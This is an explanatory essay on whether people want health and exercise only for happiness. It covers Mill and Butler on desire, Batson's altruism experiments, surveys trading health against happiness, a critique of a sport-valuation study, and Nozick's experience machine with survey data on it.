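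However, the fact that he keeps rowing doesn't prove that he wants to row for its own sake. Mill says that people often continue from habit what they began for a reason, and may even come to want a thing only because they are in the habit of choosing it. The rower may simply be used to going on Tuesdays. A desire can also outlast its purpose because the person hasn't noticed that the purpose is gone. A woman who keeps old receipts for a tax rule that no longer exists will throw them out once her accountant tells her. To find out whether the rower has a final desire, we can point out that his weight would now be fine without the rowing and ask whether he would mind stopping. If he wouldn't mind, he was probably rowing from habit.

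Mill doesn't think any of this threatens hedonism. He says that people who want money for itself want it as *part* of their happiness, and that therefore nobody wants anything except happiness. Moore, in *Hedonism*, finds a glaring contradiction here. Mill argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, but he now admits that they also desire money. Moore asks whether the actual coins are supposed to be part of someone's pleasant feelings, which they plainly aren't.

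Mill could reply that he meant the *having* of money, which makes the miser happy. But it makes the miser happy because he wants it, so this brings us back to Butler. Mill's last defence is that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for the same psychological fact. Even if this is right, it doesn't help him much. A grandmother may find it pleasant to think of her grandchildren doing well after she is dead, but what she wants is for them to do well, and she doesn't expect to enjoy it when it happens.

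The psychologists Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, distinguish a strong form of psychological hedonism, on which people's goal is always their own pleasure, from a weak form, on which people always get pleasure from reaching their goals. Mill's account of money supports at most something like the weak form, which is compatible with people wanting money, health or knowledge for its own sake.

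### Why a hedonist might want to care about other things

Many writers have noticed that people who think only about their own happiness tend not to be very happy. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism. Butler says that "disengagement is absolutely necessary to enjoyment", and that someone whose eye is always on his own interest may miss pleasures within his reach. He compares this to parents whose excessive fondness for a child does the child no good.

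Feinberg imagines a man called Jones who wants nothing except to be happy. Jones has no curiosity, hears music as noise, is bored by walks in the country, and doesn't care about sport, politics, other people or any kind of work. Feinberg thinks Jones is bound to be miserable. He thinks happy people are those who successfully pursue things such as knowledge, victory or service to others. Since some people are happy, he concludes that they must have strong desires for things other than their own happiness.

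This goes a little too far, because Jones could still enjoy a massage or a bar of chocolate. But he can't have the satisfaction of getting something he cares about, and most people would find a life without that rather bleak. Sidgwick concludes, more cautiously, that the pursuit of pleasure is self-limiting rather than futile. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible should to some extent put it out of her mind.

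Suppose two women run for pleasure. One cares only about how she feels, asks herself at every bend whether she is enjoying the run, and goes home when she isn't. The other has started to care about getting round the lake in under an hour. She hardly thinks about how she feels, and she is very pleased when she does it in fifty-nine minutes. Over the year she will probably enjoy running more than the first. She will also be more upset if she hurts her knee, so a hedonist shouldn't assume that caring about things besides how one feels always brings more pleasure, though for most people it probably does.

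A hedonist about well-being could therefore advise the first woman to want fitness for its own sake. She can't do this just by deciding that it would be worth her while. She can join a club, though, or enter a race, and let the process that Mill describes do the rest. She would then have begun for the sake of pleasure, and ended up with a desire that isn't for pleasure. (Mill recommends something similar for virtue. He thinks people are happier overall if they love it for itself, even on the occasions when it doesn't pay.)

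### Lincoln and the pigs

Even if some desires are final, it may be hard to tell which ones, because people usually feel better after getting what they want. Feinberg borrows William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic but doesn't cross the Atlantic in order to burn coal.

In the essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, gives the example of taking ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post. Taking it reduces his pain, but it doesn't follow that this was his only reason, or even his main one. He can want to be rid of the headache both for its own sake and as a means to something else. Yudkowsky concludes that to reduce all value to happiness, one must show that happiness is the *only* consequence involved in our decisions, not just that it is involved in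 most of them or is the most important consequence in all of them. He credits the point to a paper by Sober and Wilson.

That is slightly too strict. Every action has countless consequences, and a hedonist can admit this as long as happiness is the only consequence people want for its own sake. But this is still a strong claim, and a long list of cases in which happiness played some part won't prove it.

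Feinberg applies the point to a possibly untrue story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all men do good from selfishness when they passed a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets were drowning in the mud. He stopped the coach, pulled the piglets out, and explained afterwards that this too was selfish, since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had gone on. Feinberg answers that if Lincoln had cared nothing for the pigs, rescuing them couldn't have given him any peace of mind.

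But Lincoln might have been relieved when the sow's noise stopped without ever having wanted the piglets to be safe. The noise might have distressed him in the way a car alarm can make someone miserable even if he doesn't care about the car. Feinberg assumes that Lincoln's relief was the satisfaction of a desire about the pigs, but we can't tell from the story whether it was. We would have to know what Lincoln would have done if he could have got the noise out of his head by some easier method.

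### Batson's experiments

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career studying cases like this one. Batson and Shaw call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare, and egoistic if its ultimate goal is to increase one's own. An ultimate goal is the object of a final desire, so the person won't be content to bypass it, but she will lose interest in any intermediate step she doesn't need to reach it.

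They illustrate this with two colleagues, Suzie and Frank. Suzie loves music, and one morning she is unusually attentive to Frank, who is homely but well off. He wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. After lunch she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks coolly past Frank to invite John. Frank couldn't tell what she wanted until she had a way to get to the concert that didn't depend on being nice to him.

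Similarly, someone who helps a suffering person may want the suffering to stop, or may only want to stop feeling upset by it. Batson (2009) hypothesizes that empathic concern produces genuinely altruistic motives. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* contrasts this hypothesis with La Rochefoucauld's remark that even the most disinterested love is a kind of bargain. By empathic concern, Batson means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness for someone in need, as distinct from being anxious or upset oneself.

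Batson and four colleagues published the best-known test in 1981. Students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of a young woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks that she found very hard to bear. It was a recording, and she was acting. Some students expected to have to watch all the trials, while others knew they could leave after the second. The researchers also gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in. It made her seem either very like the student or very unlike her, because the researchers expected students to feel more concern for someone like themselves. Then they offered each student the chance to take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

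Among the students who thought Elaine was unlike them, 7 out of 11 took her place when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, but only 2 out of 11 did when they could leave. This suggests that many of them mainly wanted to stop feeling upset. Among those who thought she was like them, 9 out of 11 took her place when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and 10 out of 11 did when they could leave. The groups were very small, but In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article in an online psychology magazine, reports that over half a dozen experiments have used the same logic, and that people who felt little concern consistently helped less when they could easily escape.

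One objection is that a student can leave the room and still feel guilty. Perhaps the more sympathetic students expected to keep thinking about Elaine all evening, and took the shocks to avoid this. If so, leaving wouldn't have given them what they wanted.

Batson and Shaw accept that there are other egoistic explanations to rule out, and say that researchers ran more than twenty experiments over a decade to test one or more of them. If people help in order to avoid guilt, a good excuse for not helping should satisfy them just as well. If they want to feel proud of having helped, it should matter that they did it themselves, and a well-meant failure may be almost as good as a success. If they just want the other person to be all right, they should be equally content when somebody else helps, but not when the help fails. Batson and Shaw think that the results, taken together, give impressive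 support to the altruistic explanation. A critic can always propose another selfish motive, or a combination of several, but it becomes harder to believe in a motive that appears only in situations where nobody has tested for it.

In 1997, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and several colleagues made a different criticism, arguing that the conditions that make us feel concern for someone also make us feel that we overlap with them. In their studies, concern no longer predicted helping once they accounted for this sense of "oneness". They suggested that such helping may be partly directed at oneself. This might be a problem for Batson's account of which feeling produces the motive, but it is less clearly a problem for altruism. If a man feels very close to his brother, who has broken a leg, he still knows that the pain is his brother's and wants it to stop.

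Replying to a comment, Batson (2009) said that much helping clearly isn't altruistic, and that empathic concern needn't be the only source of altruism. But a single case of altruism would be enough to refute psychological hedonism.

Someone could accept everything Batson says and still hold that our reasons for wanting things always end in how somebody feels, whether ourselves or another person. A student who takes Elaine's place wants *Elaine* to stop feeling pain, and Elaine's pain is an experience. To find out whether people want health or knowledge for its own sake, we need to separate these goods from everyone's experiences, including those of the person who has them.

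### Separating the good from the experience

Frank's method works here too. We can offer someone the experience without the good, and then the good without the experience.

Yudkowsky describes an offer of the first kind. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that the real thing couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take the pills, so he seems to want more from science than joy. But he also says he wouldn't value a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. He concludes that a discovery has its full value only if it is real *and* someone takes joy in it. From his answer about the screensaver alone, we might have thought he valued beautiful things only for the experiences they bring.

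This is why we need both offers. The answers can be combined in four ways:

| The good without the experience | The experience without the good | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| She has no use for it | It suits her just as well | She wants the good only as a means to the experience |
| She still wants it | She has no use for it | She wants the good for something other than the experience |
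| She still wants it | She still wants it | She wants both, each for its own reasons |
| She has no use for it | She has no use for it | She wants the two together, or wants the good on condition that she enjoys it |

The second row doesn't mean that she wants the good for its own sake. Suppose we offer the runner a stronger heart that will never make her feel any different. If she accepts because she wants to be able to walk to choir practice at seventy-five, she still wants the heart as a means, though not as a means to a feeling. We would then have to take away the choir practice too and ask again. By then the offer is so strange that she may not know how she would answer.

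People can also turn down the experience for reasons unrelated to what they ultimately want. Someone who refuses Stock's pill may suspect that it is addictive, or that it won't work as well as he claims. Watching what people do, as Batson did, would help, but no researcher can give people good health that nobody will ever notice. For health and exercise, we have to rely on what people say and on ordinary choices that only partly separate being healthy from feeling good.

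## What choices about health and exercise reveal

Although researchers cannot give people good health that they will never notice, they can ask people whether they would choose a healthy but unhappy life. Economists have asked thousands of people questions like this, usually because governments increasingly use happiness surveys to judge their policies and want to know whether happiness is what the public wants.

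### Choosing what would make one happier

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked 2,699 people in the United States about imaginary choices. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but involves unusual hours and only about six hours of sleep. Most respondents said both which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

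People's choices matched their predictions about happiness 83% of the time. When people chose between sleep and pay, the mismatches were mostly in one direction, so they weren't just careless answers. In the waiting room, 12% of people thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the better-paid job, and only 1% did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23% and 1%. When the students chose between an apple and an orange, where little matters except which one they would enjoy, only 5% of answers were mismatched, and in no particular direction.

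The students' choices and predictions differed most when the options were following a passion and having a more practical career. Among those who expected one option to make them happier than the other, 35% would choose the practical career despite expecting to be happier following their passion.

Even the 83% figure doesn't mean that 83% of people care only about happiness. Someone may choose the happier option because the alternative isn't attractive enough. Some of the people in the waiting room considered the same career choice three times, with a different income each time. At any one income, an average of 12% gave mismatched answers, but 22% did so for at least one of the three. (This leaves out the few people whose answers didn't change consistently as the income rose.)

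People who choose the less happy option may be making a mistake. Some psychologists have suggested that people give too much weight to things they can count, such as income, and too little to how they will feel. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the other possibility, that researchers have misunderstood what people want. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about mismatches in their answers, only 7% said they had made a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret the choice. Many explained that they had weighed their own happiness against their family's, or short-lived happiness against long-term success. Weighing their family's happiness against their own is a problem for psychological hedonism, but weighing long-term success might not be, because people may expect success to make them happy later.

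The students also compared the options on twelve aspects of life, including their own happiness, health and sense of purpose. Their own happiness was by far the best single predictor of their choices, explaining 38% of the variation by itself. The other eleven aspects together explained 21%. All twelve explained 41%, only three percentage points more than happiness alone.

The result for health seems to support hedonism. With happiness left out of the calculation, when a student rated an option one point better for her health, her choice moved towards it by 0.07 of a point on a six-point scale. With happiness included, this fell to 0.00, while the figure for sense of purpose fell only from 0.21 to 0.12. We would expect this if the students wanted purpose partly for its own sake and health only because it would make them happier.

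However, most of the choices had little to do with health, and half the students were 21 or younger. Even the students' answers are mixed. The figure for health was 0.18 in the choice between socialising and getting enough sleep, even with happiness included. But it was close to zero in the choice between the two jobs, although one of them meant sleeping six hours a night, which can't be very good for anyone.

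The method also has a problem, which Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) point out in *Would you choose to be happy?* A woman who wants health for its own sake may also expect it to make her happier. She will then name the same option when asked which she would choose and which would make her happier, and we might wrongly conclude that she only wants to be happy. They credit an anonymous reviewer with an analogy. Suppose we ask people which of two lives they would choose and in which they would smile more. They will probably pick the same life both times, but it doesn't follow that their main goal is to smile.

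### Health without happiness, and happiness without health

To avoid this problem, Adler and colleagues included happiness in the description of each life. One pair contrasts a life in which you feel satisfied with your life but don't have enough money to get by with one in which you have enough money but don't feel satisfied. Other pairs set happiness against physical health, family, career success or education. "Happiness" could mean being satisfied with life, feeling happy, or feeling that what one does is worthwhile. The survey had 6,437 respondents in the UK and 6,555 in the US.

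On average across the short descriptions, about three-fifths of people chose the happier life, but they were much less likely to choose it when it meant being in poor health. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same three researchers and Amanda Henwood, gives the British figures. Each row shows a range because the figures varied with the kind of happiness the description mentioned.

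| What the happier life lacked | British respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| Career success | 71–82% |
| Education | 62–72% |
| Family | 59–69% |
| Income | 57–67% |
| Physical health | 29–43% |

Many people choose a healthy life in which they aren't happy, which would be strange if they wanted health only because it makes them happy. Most people seem willing to give up a successful career to be happy, but not their health.

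However, people may have assumed things that the descriptions didn't state. Someone who reads that she will be in poor health is likely to assume that she will die sooner. She may also think that unhappiness is easier to reverse than heart damage. Both assumptions would give a hedonist reason to choose the healthy life.

The 2021 survey, of 2,005 people in the UK and 2,003 in the US, was designed to rule these reasons out. Its instructions said that both lives would be equally long and that nothing about either life would change. One choice was between feeling happy in poor physical health and not feeling happy in excellent physical health. Across all three kinds of happiness, people chose the happier life about half the time. So some of the earlier preference for health may have been a preference for a longer life. We can't be sure, because different people answered the 2021 survey, and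 half of them had first read a note about how people adapt to illness.

Even so, about half the answers favoured health. A hedonist can reply that "poor physical health" suggests pain, breathlessness and bad nights, and that adding "you feel happy" doesn't make readers forget these, since a happy person can be in pain. If so, those who chose the healthy life may have been comparing one sort of bad experience with another. A list theorist can reply that the healthy life suggests being able to climb hills and carry one's grandchildren, which might be worth having even for someone who isn't happy.

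To test these suggestions, we would have to tell people that the woman in poor health has no pain and can do everything she wants. But then her poor health would be like the leaky heart valve that its owner never notices, and we would expect few people to give up much happiness to avoid it. The surveys therefore give some reason to think that people don't want health only as a means to *happiness*, as they understand the word, but much less reason to think that they want it for its own sake.

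Adler and colleagues found that people's own physical health was the best predictor of their choice. Healthier people were more likely to choose the healthy life over the happy one. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life when choosing for themselves.

Perhaps people in poor health choose happiness because they know illness is bearable. But older people, who presumably also know something about illness, were much more likely to choose health. Another explanation of the first result is that people come to want what they already have and care less about what they can't get. Someone who has given up hope of being healthy might protect herself by deciding that health doesn't matter very much.

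### Getting used to being ill

Many people who become seriously ill or disabled are eventually happier than they expected to be. The OECD's *Subjective well-being valuation*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, calls this hedonic adaptation and says people typically can't predict how far they will adapt. If that is right, healthy people may choose health over happiness partly because they can't imagine being both ill and happy.

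Adler and colleagues tested this by giving a randomly chosen half of their 2021 respondents a short note saying that many people with chronic illnesses or disabilities adapt in time and live fulfilling lives. People who read the note were more likely to choose the happy life, but the note affected their choices much less than their own health did. So failing to imagine a happy life with illness doesn't seem to explain most of the preference for health, unless a short note is too weak to change what people imagine.

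Information about how people cope with a condition may well be too weak to change how we feel about it. We can read that people cope with blindness and still feel horror at the thought of going blind. *Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013) recommends the more specific step of including reported life satisfaction in the description of a health condition, as a concise way of conveying what it is like to live with it. Adler and colleagues also mention earlier studies in which information about being ill, as opposed to becoming ill, changed people's answers to "time trade-off" questions. These ask how much of the rest of your life you would give up to spend the remainder in good health.

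People also don't always adapt completely to illness. Downward and Dawson, in *Is it pleasure or health from leisure that we benefit from most?*, use a survey of 14,913 people in England, who rated their happiness from 1 to 10. Those with a long-standing illness rated it about 0.4 of a point lower than people similar in age, income, work and marital status. This is some evidence that sick people aren't as happy as everyone else, but it doesn't show how much illness affects happiness, because some of them may have been ill because they were unhappy, or have had an illness such as depression.

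Some patients may nevertheless adapt completely. Suppose a woman has been on dialysis for six years. She reports her mood several times a day for a month, and her ratings average the same as her healthy neighbour's. But when a researcher asks her a time trade-off question, she says she would swap ten more years on dialysis for eight years in good health.

One explanation is that she values health itself, or something that health makes possible, such as visiting her sister in Australia. She may not be miserable about missing her sister, but she would still give up two years of life to be able to go.

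Another is that she misjudges her own feelings. When someone asks her about dialysis, she thinks about the needles and the long afternoons in the clinic, and forgets that she spends most of the week thinking about other things. She may imagine that good health would make her much happier, when she would soon get used to it.

Or her mood ratings may leave something out. After six years, she may rate a day a seven if she isn't too tired, whereas her neighbour would rate the same day a four. She may also care about experiences that don't affect her mood much, such as feeling that she is doing something worthwhile. The OECD's chapter gives a correlation of only 0.23 between satisfaction with life and pleasant feelings, and of 0.14 between pleasant feelings and a sense of purpose. It also says that having children does little for people's moods but goes with a much stronger sense of meaning.

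We could learn more if she had a successful transplant. Suppose she kept rating her mood for a year, found that it hadn't improved, and was quite sure she was using the scale as before. If she still said health was worth two years of life, we could no longer attribute her answer to a mistaken prediction. She might give Australia as her reason, in which case she wanted health as a means, though perhaps not to pleasure. Or she might say it's just good to have a body that works, and we would have to decide whether she was reporting a final desire or a pleasant feeling that her ratings had missed.

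Happiness ratings seem to miss some things that a hedonist ought to care about. Dolan (2011) reports that if we value health by its effects on reported happiness, we will give mental health more priority relative to physical functioning and pain than if we go by people's preferences. He adds that researchers need to check how robust this finding is and explain it. A list theorist could say of physical functioning that people want to be able to walk whether or not it makes them happier. But it would be odd to say this about pain, because pain is a clear example of an unpleasant experience. If people care more about avoiding pain than their happiness ratings suggest, the most likely explanation is that the ratings don't fully measure how bad pain feels. The same may be true of other unpleasant experiences that come with illness, so a gap between happiness ratings and preferences isn't in itself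 a good argument against hedonism.

### What people get out of exercise

The OECD's chapter also describes Mappiness, a phone app that beeps at random moments and asks people how they feel, what they are doing and whom they are with. George MacKerron and Susana Mourato used it to collect more than 500,000 answers from over 18,000 people in the UK. People's happiness was about 6% higher when they were doing sports, running or exercising, and about 3% higher during quieter activities such as watching wildlife.

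The app collects many answers from each person, so the researchers could compare people with themselves at other times. The result therefore isn't due to cheerful people exercising more than gloomy ones. But people may go running on days when they already feel well and stay on the sofa when they don't, so part of the 6% could be a cause of running rather than an effect of it.

Even if running makes her happier, that may not be why she runs. On a wet morning, she may expect to hate every minute, go anyway because she promised to train with a friend, and be surprised by how much she enjoys it. The pleasure can't have been her reason if she didn't expect it. It might be why she goes again, but we can't tell that from the happiness ratings she enters on her phone.

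Downward and Dawson ask whether exercise that is intense enough to meet health guidelines does more for happiness than gentler exercise. They start with an equation of roughly this form:

happiness = constant + *b* × minutes of sport + *c* × income + other factors

The value of a minute of sport, in thousands of pounds, is *b*/*c*, where *b* is the happiness associated with an extra minute of sport and *c* is the happiness associated with an extra £1,000 of income. For low-intensity sport, *b* was 0.00074 and *c* was 0.0052, so a minute was worth about £140. For sport that met a target of three half-hour sessions a week at moderate intensity, *b* was 0.0065 and *c* was 0.0051, so a minute was worth about £1,270.

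They then multiply these values by the average time people spent on each kind of sport over four weeks, which was 334 minutes for low-intensity sport and 29 minutes for sport that met the target. Before rounding, the totals are £47,620 and £37,300 respectively. They conclude that governments should focus more on fun and company, and less on intensity, when they promote sport.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the totals. Low-intensity sport has the larger total only because people do over eleven times as much of it. Someone with half an hour to spare needs to know which kind of sport would do more for her in that time, and on these figures the more intense kind would do nine times as much.

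The value per minute has problems too. Happy people may play more sport, so Downward and Dawson can't simply compare people who play with people who don't. Instead, they use the month of the interview and whether there is a sports facility within twenty minutes, which should affect how much sport people play without directly affecting how happy they are. If people play less in winter and are also a little less happy then, the method attributes the difference in happiness to the sport.

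Things like living near a facility affect both kinds of sport at once. Living near one was associated with about 61 more minutes of low-intensity sport and about 9 more minutes of more intense sport. Suppose it was also associated with being 0.06 of a point happier. Each calculation includes only one kind of sport, so it attributes the whole 0.06 to that kind. The result is about 0.001 of a point per minute for low-intensity sport and nearly 0.007 for more intense sport, even if people enjoy both equally. This may explain much of the ninefold difference.

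The estimates are also very uncertain. Each value of *b* is only about twice its standard error, so the true value could be close to zero or about double the estimate. Both totals are around twice the sample's average income or more, which is a good reason not to take them literally. The study supports the modest claim that sport makes people happier, but it provides very little evidence about which kind does so more.

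The study asked people how happy they were at the time, so even a perfect version would leave out much of what exercise is for. A man of forty who exercises to protect his heart expects most of the benefit decades later. A hedonist should count the pain the man avoids at seventy, and Bloodworth would count the things the man can still do at that age. Neither affects how he feels at forty, unless he enjoys knowing that he is looking after himself.

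### Whether people choose what is good for them

Most of these studies asked about hypothetical choices, so people who chose health over happiness may have been giving the answer that sounded responsible. But Adler and colleagues describe a 2014 study of real choices, in which Benjamin and others looked at how American medical graduates ranked hospital training programmes. The graduates had a strong reason to answer honestly, because a matching system used their rankings to assign them to programmes. They also rated each programme on things such as prestige, stress and career prospects. These factors still had very different weights in explaining the rankings than in explaining how happy the graduates expected to be.

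Some evidence points the other way. Adler and colleagues mention a study in which Marc Fleurbaey and Hannes Schwandt asked Americans whether they could think of feasible changes that would raise their own happiness scores. The results suggested that about 90% of people try to maximise their happiness. This may partly depend on the question, since people who have just rated their happiness and then have to think of ways to improve it are likely to be thinking about happiness already.

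People can also choose health for the sake of others. A father may prefer the healthy, unhappy life because he has to drive his children to school and doesn't want them to spend their twenties nursing him. This would be a good reason for his choice, but it wouldn't show that the healthy life is better *for him*. Similarly, someone who diverts a trolley onto himself to save others isn't choosing what is best for himself.

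Asking people to choose for someone else can reduce this problem. Adler and colleagues (2021) found that people were a little more likely to choose the happy life for a friend than for themselves. Perhaps they were thinking more about what would be good for the friend and less about the friend's duties. But we also tend to want our friends to be happy because unhappy friends are hard to watch, so these choices aren't purely about the friend's good either.

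In 2017, Adler and colleagues asked people both which life was better and which they would choose. The first question sounds closer to one about well-being, but "better" can also mean more admirable or more useful. Someone might say that a healthy doctor who never enjoys anything has a better life than a cheerful invalid because the doctor cures many patients.

Even without these complications, we would still need a theory of well-being to infer what benefits people from what they choose. Benjamin and colleagues note that economists often treat people's preferences as defining their welfare, whereas psychologists often identify welfare with the happiness people experience. Suppose a man chooses a healthy life over a happier one and spends the next thirty years fit but rather unhappy. The psychologist will say that he chose badly, and the economist will say that he got what he preferred. They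 can agree about everything he chose and felt, so another survey won't resolve their disagreement. If at seventy he wishes he had chosen to be happy, the economist will also have to decide which of his preferences defines his welfare.

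## What the experience machine shows

People who read about a healthy but unhappy life in a survey can always imagine pleasures and pains that the description leaves out. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) tried to avoid this problem in *The Experience Machine* by describing a machine that controls everything a person feels. Neuropsychologists would stimulate your brain while you floated in a tank, making it seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you would come out briefly to choose your next two years of experiences from a large library, but while inside you would believe that everything was really happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. Nozick asks whether you would plug in for life.

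Nozick thinks we wouldn't plug into the experience machine, and gives three reasons. We want to actually write novels and make friends, not just feel as though we had. We also care what we are like as people, whereas someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly, kind nor unkind. And many people want contact with something deeper than a world made by humans. He also imagines a "transformation machine", which would turn us into whatever sort of person we wanted to be, and a "result machine", which would produce any result in the world that we would have produced. He thinks we would still be dissatisfied, because these machines would be living our lives for us.

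The experience machine could give a runner the feeling of cold air, of climbing the last hill and of glowing in the shower afterwards while she floats in a tank. If she runs only for how it feels, she has no reason to prefer a real run.

Many philosophers have thought that this example refutes hedonism more or less at once. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, lists twenty-eight authors who said or implied that it does. But an argument from what people would choose to what is good for them needs several steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* suggests that it works best as an argument about what explains people's reactions, which we can set out like this:

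1. Most people would refuse to plug in.
2. The best explanation of their refusal is that they value something besides how their lives feel, and value it for its own sake.
3. The best explanation of why so many people value this thing is that it is good for them in itself.
4. So something besides experience is good for people in itself.

If the conclusion is true, both hedonism and experientialism are false. Desire theorists can explain the refusal by saying instead that plugging in is bad for people who want a real life. Nozick wouldn't accept this explanation. In a later version from 1989, he says that a connection with reality matters whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it matters.

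### Choosing a life and comparing two lives

A person's decision about the machine depends on more than her own good. She may refuse because she thinks plugging in would be cowardly, or because she can't bear to leave her children, even though Nozick tells her to ignore that concern. Her refusal is some evidence against psychological hedonism but weaker evidence about well-being, since people often choose things that aren't best for them.

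A person's decision to enter the machine can also mislead us, by suggesting that living in reality has no value for her. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) describes someone who is alone and in constant pain, achieves nothing, and can escape only by plugging in. She would surely be better off in the machine. But we can accept this and still think that living in reality is good for people, just as a man who sells his father's watch to pay for an operation needn't think the watch is worthless.

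In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp avoids both problems by asking us to compare two lives that feel the same. P writes a great novel, is kind and brave, makes scientific discoveries, takes her own decisions and enjoys all of it. Q has been on an experience machine since birth that replays P's experiences to her. Hedonism implies that P and Q are equally well off. Crisp defends hedonism but admits that most of us will recoil from this implication.

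The philosopher Eden Lin has defended using the machine in this way. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, present his version with the added condition that nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine. The argument is much shorter than the one about plugging in:

1. P's life and Q's life feel exactly the same.
2. P's life is better for P than Q's life is for Q.
3. So how good a life is for someone doesn't depend only on how it feels.

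In this comparison, nobody has to leave her family or trust the machine, and both women have the same amount of pleasure. If their lives feel the same, a hedonist has to deny that P is better off.

The comparison doesn't show which missing good explains the difference between P's life and Q's, since Q has no novel, no discoveries and no friends. It also doesn't show that these goods would benefit someone who didn't enjoy them. Crisp's R has P's achievements but none of P's pleasure, and her life may still be worth nothing to her.

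Bramble doubts that we can imagine P and Q properly. He is tempted to say that there is only one stream of experiences, and so only one person. He also wonders whether anyone could copy the experience of making a free choice. The first doubt seems mistaken, because two people could have exactly the same headache and still be two people in pain. The second may be right, but P would presumably still seem better off if the copy were very slightly imperfect.

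Bramble's main reply to Nozick is that the machine might not be able to give us the full pleasures of love and friendship. People who don't love us get small things wrong, such as when to be patient and when to tease, and he thinks a machine with nobody behind it would too. Plugging in would then be worse for us *because* we would enjoy life less. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this contradicts Nozick's description of the machine. The reply also doesn't apply to Q, because she gets the experiences that P has with people who really love P.

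In Bramble's own example, a Same-Experiences Machine works out how your life would have gone if you hadn't plugged in, and then gives you exactly those experiences. He thinks plugging in makes no difference to your well-being. Readers who disagree may be thinking of the people they would leave behind. That concern doesn't arise for a hermit who spends thirty years trying to prove a theorem and never tells anyone about it. In one life he proves it, and in the other he lies in a tank while a machine feeds him the experience of proving it. Many people will still think he has missed something in the tank, though perhaps less than they thought Q had.

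### Making pleasure depend on the facts

A hedonist might deny that P and Q have the same experiences. P has the experience of really writing a novel, and Q doesn't, even though neither could tell the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if the world can change what someone's experience is in a way they can't notice, it is hard to see why it couldn't also directly change how valuable that experience is.

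A related suggestion is to count pleasures for less when they are based on a mistake. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, discusses a rule of this kind, adapted from Fred Feldman. If someone takes pleasure of intensity *I* in a state of affairs, then:

- if the state of affairs is real, the pleasure adds *I* to her well-being;
- if it isn't real, the pleasure adds *n* × *I*, where *n* is well below 1 but above 0.

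Suppose P and Q each get 100 units of pleasure from having written a novel, and *n* is 0.1. Then P's pleasure is worth 100 to her, and Q's is worth 10. This is the answer most people wanted, but the rule gives it only because it counts something besides how the two women feel. Berkovski concludes that hedonism modified in this way is indistinguishable from its denial. Feldman might still want to call the theory hedonism, since every benefit it recognizes involves some pleasure, but he can't say that feeling the same makes Q as well off as P.

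### Testing people's reactions

Nozick asked only his readers whether they would plug in. Weijers surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student read one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's original.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reverses Nozick's question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in an experience machine and to say whether they wanted to leave. He told a third of them nothing about their real lives, another third that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and the rest that they were really millionaire artists in Monaco.

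In another of Weijers's scenarios, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else. Rowland later changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online.

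| Scenario | Number of people | Preferred reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 79 | 84% |
| Already in a machine, real life unknown (De Brigard) | 24 | 54% |
| Already in a machine, really a prisoner (De Brigard) | 24 | 13% |
| Already in a machine, really an artist in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine (Weijers) | 77 | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 81 | 90% |

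The first row supports the claim that most people would refuse to plug in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found the same in 2018 with a shorter version of Nozick's story, but with a smaller majority of 71%.

But many people refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with valuing reality. About a third of the students who rejected Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored part of the story, such as that the machine might not work. Another 9% gave reasons such as that coming out every two years would be depressing. Philosophers aren't obviously better at accepting the story as told. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality either ignored part of the story or added something to it, compared with 39% of other people. These results make it less likely that people refuse because they value something besides experience.

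De Brigard's results also challenge this explanation. If people refuse to plug in because reality matters so much to them, we would expect most people who are already in a machine to want to leave. Only about half did, even when a life of luxury was waiting for them. De Brigard thinks people prefer what they are used to, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) and adds that an aversion to risk may also affect people's choices.

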